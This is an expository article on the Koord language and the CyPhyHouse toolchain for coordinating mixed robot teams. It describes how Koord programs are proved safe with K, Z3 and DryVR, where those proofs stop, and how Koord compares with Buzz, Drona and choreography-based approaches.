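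The tests had no failures as long as the wireless network met the group's assumptions. They show that the same Koord program can coordinate a mixed team of real vehicles, which StarL's portability test did not show. But the group did not report how often the network failed to meet those assumptions or what happened then, so the failure rate on a busy Wi-Fi network is unknown. The program's performance outdoors, where positions are much less accurate, is also unknown.

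It is also uncertain whether Koord makes programming easier. The CyPhyHouse paper announced a user study as future work, and Ghosh's dissertation of the same year still listed user studies as future work. By then more than 25 people had used CyPhyHouse, for applications such as formation flight and surveillance. Ghosh took their experience as a sign that the toolchain could make distributed robotics more accessible, but did not report how long they needed or what mistakes they made.

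### Koord, ROS and Buzz

A programmer could write LineForm with ROS alone. Each drone would publish its position on a topic and subscribe to its neighbours' topics. The programmer would then have to decide how to handle old readings and, in a program that assigns tasks, how to stop two robots from taking the same one. In Koord, robots exchange positions by reading and writing an array, and the language's rounds and atomic blocks handle old readings and conflicts over tasks.

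Buzz is a closer rival. Pinciroli, Lee-Brown and Beltrame (2015) presented it as a language for mixed swarms, and ROSBuzz later connected it to ROS. Ghosh and colleagues write that Buzz lacks abstractions like Koord's for planning paths and sharing variables. They also object that every robot must run the Buzz virtual machine, whereas Koord needs only standard ROS and Python packages.

The objection about shared variables is too strong, because Buzz has a shared table called "virtual stigmergy", after the way ants and termites coordinate by changing their surroundings. Each robot keeps a copy of the table. When a robot changes an entry, it attaches a timestamp and its own number, and the robots pass the change from neighbour to neighbour until their copies agree. Koord differs in guaranteeing that all copies will agree by the next round, while Buzz guarantees only that they will agree eventually.

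The virtual machine takes up only 12 kilobytes, which Pinciroli and colleagues say is small enough for most robots in swarm research. Many of those robots are far too small to run ROS and Python.

Buzz's designers focused more on coping with unreliable networks. In *From design to deployment*, St-Onge, Varadharajan and colleagues (2020) tested a task-allocation program on six simulated robots while dropping some of their messages. With up to 20 percent of messages lost, every robot reached its assigned place in every run. With 90 percent lost, an average of 70 percent of the robots did. They also simulated teams of up to 48 robots and ran the program outdoors on five or six real ones, usually a mix of several kinds of drone and a wheeled rover. St-Onge and colleagues say that a Buzz script can run unmodified both in simulation and in the field, and that users can update it by radio during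 a mission.

When a Buzz program needs the whole team to act together, the programmer can add a barrier where the robots wait until all of them are ready. Koord in effect puts a barrier in every round, so Buzz is the better choice for a large swarm with patchy communication. But Koord's stricter synchronization gives the programmer a much simpler set of possible behaviours to reason about, and Koord comes with a prover, which Buzz lacks.

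### After 2020

Mitra's group extended CyPhyHouse's simulator for SkyTrakx, a toolkit for designing and testing traffic rules for drones. SkyTrakx doesn't depend on the Koord language. Its users describe the rules as communicating state machines, and other tools help prove them safe. In an Illinois thesis, *SkyTrakx with ROSplane*, Ni (2021) added fixed-wing aircraft and mixed fleets.

Koord's documentation was still unfinished in September 2026. CyPhyHouse's *Koord Programming Framework* gave instructions for compiling a program but had a "TODO" in place of the introduction and the example code.

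Other groups have kept working on the same problem. In *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype*, Audrito, Basso and colleagues (2026) used a method designed for devices that communicate with others nearby, and tested their robots in a university library. *RobotFleet* (2025) describes a system with a central planner for teams of different kinds of robots. As in CyPhyHouse, the user describes each robot in a configuration file, but the file lists what the robot can do, and the system generates code for tasks stated in ordinary language.

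*GenSwarm* (2025) goes further in that direction. It uses language models to turn a user's instructions into a list of constraints and then into code for the whole team. It installs the code on simulated or real robots and improves it using video analysis and people's comments. Mitra's group had wanted a person to write this part of the program and a prover to check it.

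## How Koord programs are proved safe, and where the proofs stop

Koord's prover works on the same program that the robots run. In StarL, Lin and Mitra had to describe the intersection program a second time for PVS, and nothing guaranteed that this description matched the Java code. Ghosh and colleagues made the second description unnecessary by defining the meaning of Koord in a form that a computer can execute. They also split each safety proof into a part about the program, which does not depend on the platform, and a part about how a particular kind of robot moves during a round.

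### Running an event on unknown values

They wrote the definition in K, a framework for defining programming languages. K takes a grammar and a set of rules, each describing how one kind of statement changes the state, and produces an interpreter for the language. For example, the rule for assigning to a shared variable updates both the robot's own copy and the shared one.

K can also run an event on symbols instead of numbers. If drone 2 reads its neighbours' positions as *u* and *v*, LineForm's event sets its target to (*u* + *v*)/2, whatever *u* and *v* are. This symbolic execution produces a formula that links the state after the event to the state before it, with a separate case for each branch of an *if* statement. The prover then uses Z3 to search this formula for values that make the event break the invariant.

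The invariant must also stay true throughout the following period δ, while the controllers move the robots. Checking it only at the end of the round would miss a drone that left the permitted area and returned.

### Why the order of events does not matter

The robots can run their events in any order within a round, and ten robots have 3,628,800 possible orders. Ghosh and colleagues use a simple lemma to avoid checking each order: if every event of every robot preserves the invariant, so does any sequence of these events.

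Suppose robot 4 goes first and robot 7 second. Robot 4 starts in a state where the invariant holds and leaves the team in another such state, where robot 7 starts. Z3 has already covered robot 7 starting there, because its check includes every state where the invariant holds, not only those that occur at the start of a round. The same reasoning applies to each later robot, so ten robots need only ten checks for each event in the program.

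The lemma works only for an inductive invariant, which the programmer has to supply. Ghosh's dissertation offers a second tool for programmers who can't. It runs the K definition for a fixed number of rounds, tries the different orders of events and checks each state that the program reaches. The number of orders becomes a problem again, and the tool took eight minutes to check two rounds of Fischer's protocol, a well-known mutual exclusion algorithm, with just two robots.

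Ghosh also used this tool to test different round lengths, δ. In a program that switches a heater on and off, the temperature stayed within its limits when δ was 40, 50 or 75 seconds, but not when δ was 100 or 125. With the longer rounds, the heater could stay on or off for too long before the program made its next decision.

### Keeping a line of drones inside a fence

The first case study is a geofence for LineForm. If all the drones start inside a box, they should stay inside it. The invariant is that each drone's position and its entry in the shared array *x* are both in the box. It has to include *x* because the drones calculate their targets from it.

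Ghosh and colleagues first ran the prover with no assumptions about how drones fly. The formulas represent a drone's motion by a function, *traj*, that gives its position at any time in the round, and this function was left unconstrained. The formulas therefore allowed a drone to jump from the middle of the box to a point outside it, so the proof failed and Z3 returned a counterexample.

They then added a controller assumption that if a drone's position and target are both in the box when the motion begins, the drone stays in the box for the whole round. With this assumption, the proof succeeded. On each axis, if *u* and *v* both lie between the sides of the box, so does their average, so the new target is in the box. The drone's position was already in the box, so by the assumption the drone stays there for the rest of the round. The formula in the paper covers the inner drones. The end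 drones receive no target, so their safety depends on their staying where they are.

To show that a particular drone satisfies the assumption, Ghosh and colleagues used DryVR on simulated flights of a drone model called Hector Quadrotor. DryVR estimates how quickly flights from slightly different starting points diverge. It then widens each simulated flight into a tube that should contain all the flights starting nearby, though this guarantee is only probabilistic.

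With one set of controller settings, the tube extended past the target and out of the box. Settings that made the drone settle sooner kept the tube inside, and Ghosh and colleagues did not have to change LineForm or repeat its half of the proof.

These simulations covered flights from one small region to another. To extend the result to the whole box, Ghosh and colleagues relied on symmetry. The model drone flies the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so shifted and rotated copies of the tube describe its other flights. Each copy still has to fit inside the box, which is hardest when the target is close to the edge.

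### Position without velocity

The controller assumption refers to a drone's position and target, but not its velocity. Consider a drone 10 centimetres from the edge of the box, flying towards the edge at 2 metres a second, with its target behind it. Its position and target are both in the box, so by the assumption it should stay inside. But if it can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 centimetres to stop, and after a tenth of a second it will be 7.5 centimetres outside the box. Better controller settings can't solve this, because the drone can't brake hard enough.

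This situation could easily arise in LineForm, where drones receive a new target every round, often while they are still moving. Ghosh and colleagues don't state how fast the drones were moving when the simulated flights started. If they started at rest, the DryVR result covers flights from a standstill to a fixed target, but not a change of target mid-flight.

The problem arises because the formal model calculates the new values of a robot's ports from their old values and the elapsed time. LineForm's *Motion* module has no port for velocity, so two drones with the same position and target must move identically in the model, even if one is hovering and the other is flying at full speed.

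Koord allows a fix, because a module could include a velocity port. The invariant could then require every drone to have enough room to stop before the edge. A drone with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, and the controller assumption would have to guarantee that the drone always keeps this much room. That is harder to check than the original assumption, but a real drone could satisfy it.

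### Keeping delivery robots apart

The task-allocation program, which the Koord paper calls Delivery, has two requirements. No two robots may come closer than a distance ε, and exactly one robot must visit each point. Ghosh and colleagues present a proof of only the first. They refer readers to Ghosh's dissertation for the full proof, but its chapter on the program doesn't prove the second requirement either.

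The argument uses two distances besides ε. Before a robot takes a task, its path must be more than ρ away from every path the other robots have published. While it travels, it must stay within β of its own path. The robots are then safe if 2β + ε ≤ ρ.

Two of the group's drones, each 40 centimetres square, can touch if their centres are less than 57 centimetres apart, so let ε be 60 centimetres. If each drone can stray 20 centimetres from its path, ρ must be at least 100 centimetres. Drones on paths more than 100 centimetres apart will then stay more than 60 centimetres apart, even if each drifts 20 centimetres towards the other. If they could stray 25 centimetres, drones on the same paths could end up little more than 50 centimetres apart, which is close enough to touch.

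The program calls the function *pathIsClear* to compare a new path with the published ones. Its nested loops would complicate the proof, so Ghosh and colleagues give the prover a function summary, a statement about the function's output, in place of the code. The summary is that the function returns *false* whenever the new path is within ρ of any published path.

The controller assumption is that a robot stays within β of its path, but only until it arrives. A robot that finds no clear path publishes its current position without checking how close it is to the other robots' paths. If a hovering drone has drifted, it could already be too close to a path that another robot has reserved. A complete argument therefore also needs a limit on how far idle robots move.

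DryVR showed that the drone model stayed within β of a test path, but could not show the same for the car model. The path contained a turn that the car could make only by reversing, and the region computed for the car extended beyond the permitted band. Because that region is an overestimate, the car may still stay within the band, but the safety proof is incomplete for any team that includes such a car. The group's arena tests used mixed teams of cars and drones.

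One remedy is to increase β for the car and ρ to match, though robots would then wait longer for clear paths. Another is to plan only paths that the car can follow closely. The planner for the real cars accounted for their steering, but Ghosh does not report a DryVR check of those paths. Both DryVR results are also for simulated vehicles. Ghosh and colleagues leave it to hardware engineers to test whether a real robot meets the assumptions.

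### A shared map, and the time the proofs took

In the third case study, robots use laser scans to build a shared map of obstacles. The invariant is that every grid square marked as occupied contains an obstacle. The proof relies on a function summary stating that merging two correct maps gives a correct map. An empty map would satisfy this invariant. Ghosh lists a separate requirement that the robots eventually map the whole area, but doesn't prove it.

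The table gives the time for each proof. The last column includes building the formulas as well as solving them.

| Program | Robots | Symbolic execution in K | Building formulas and running Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineForm, on a line | 3 | 5 s | 9 s |
| LineForm, on a line | 15 | 5 s | 54 s |
| Delivery | 3 | 10 s | 11 s |
| Delivery | 10 | 13 s | 18 s |
| Mapping | 3 | 9 s | 15 s |
| Mapping | 10 | 9 s | 60 s |

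Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the method can scale to tens of robots. That seems plausible, since the time for LineForm grew only slightly faster than team size. However, each result holds for one team size, whereas StarL's PVS proof covered any number of vehicles. The times also exclude the DryVR analysis and the effort of finding the invariants, summaries and assumptions.

### What the proofs take for granted

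All three proofs assume that every update arrives before the next round and that no robot fails. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these assumptions keep the formal definition manageable, and that experiments show it is easy to check whether a platform meets them. But a check before the mission can't ensure that the network will stay fast enough during it. Ghosh suggests studying weaker guarantees for the shared memory in future.

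The prover handles loops by writing out every repetition, so it needs a list of fixed length. The proof for Delivery used a list of four tasks, while the robots in the arena had 20. The argument probably holds for longer lists, because the program treats every task the same way, but the published proof doesn't cover them. Ghosh and colleagues point out that proving loop invariants is a difficult research problem in itself.

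They also place the correctness of *pathIsClear* outside the scope of the case study. This omission is more serious because the separation between the robots depends on that function. If it wrongly accepted a path, the robots could collide even though the proof had succeeded. But the function is an ordinary geometric calculation, and software verification has established methods for checking such functions.

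None of the proofs shows that the robots will finish their work. With the distances used above, Delivery can get stuck. Suppose two drones finish on paths 101 centimetres apart, and each stops 15 centimetres off its path, towards the other. They are 71 centimetres apart, which is safe. But any new path starts at a drone's current position, so it starts less than 100 centimetres from the other drone, and *pathIsClear* must reject it. If both drones stay where they are, neither can take another task. Ghosh and colleagues planned to extend their method to progress properties.

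The proofs apply to Koord programs as defined in K, but the robots run Python code generated by a separate compiler. Ghosh and colleagues say that the programs' behaviour on real robots conforms to the definition, and cite their experiments, but give no proof that the compiler is correct. This is still an improvement on StarL, where each new application needed its own hand-written model. All Koord applications share one compiler and middleware, so fixing an error there benefits every program.

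### Two other approaches

Drona, the drone framework mentioned earlier, divides the work in a similar way. People prove by hand that its path planner and the code that follows the paths are correct, and a model checker then explores the program's states. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, the model checker covers only a limited number of steps, while an inductive proof covers runs of any length. But Drona's search doesn't require an inductive invariant, and in a mail-delivery program it found bugs within minutes that hours of random simulation had missed. Drona also allows for small differences between the robots' clocks, which Koord's formal model ignores.

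In *Multiparty Motion Coordination* (Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey, 2020), the programmer begins with a choreography, which describes the messages the whole team may exchange and the motions the robots perform together. Each motion has a contract that includes the conditions for starting the motion, what it guarantees while it runs, how long it takes and what space the robot occupies.

These contracts can include velocity. In one example, a cart starts at rest, accelerates to the midpoint of its route and then brakes to a stop at the end. For a 4-metre route, with acceleration and braking both at 1 metre per second squared, the contract gives a speed of 2 metres per second at the midpoint and a journey time of 4 seconds. A checker can therefore work out the cart's position and speed at every moment.

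The checker uses a solver called dReal to confirm that the robots' spaces never overlap and that each robot's guarantees satisfy the others' assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues prove that a program passing all the checks is free of collisions and never reaches a state where no robot can continue. The second property would not rule out the standstill in Delivery, though, because those robots can still run their events. In every round they look for a clear path, fail to find one and publish their positions again.

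In a sorting task with two robot arms and a cart, the method took 40 minutes to check that the motions were compatible, and the programmer had to specify by hand how to divide up the space. Robots working together can also perform only one motion at a time that messages may not interrupt, which rules out complex joint manoeuvres. Delivery's robots choose tasks and paths as they go, so Koord suits them better than a choreography that fixes the possible exchanges in advance.

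Majumdar and colleagues also assume that the robots move as the contracts specify. Their cart estimated its position from its own movements alone, and the error grew as it drove, so they reset its position by hand after each delivery.
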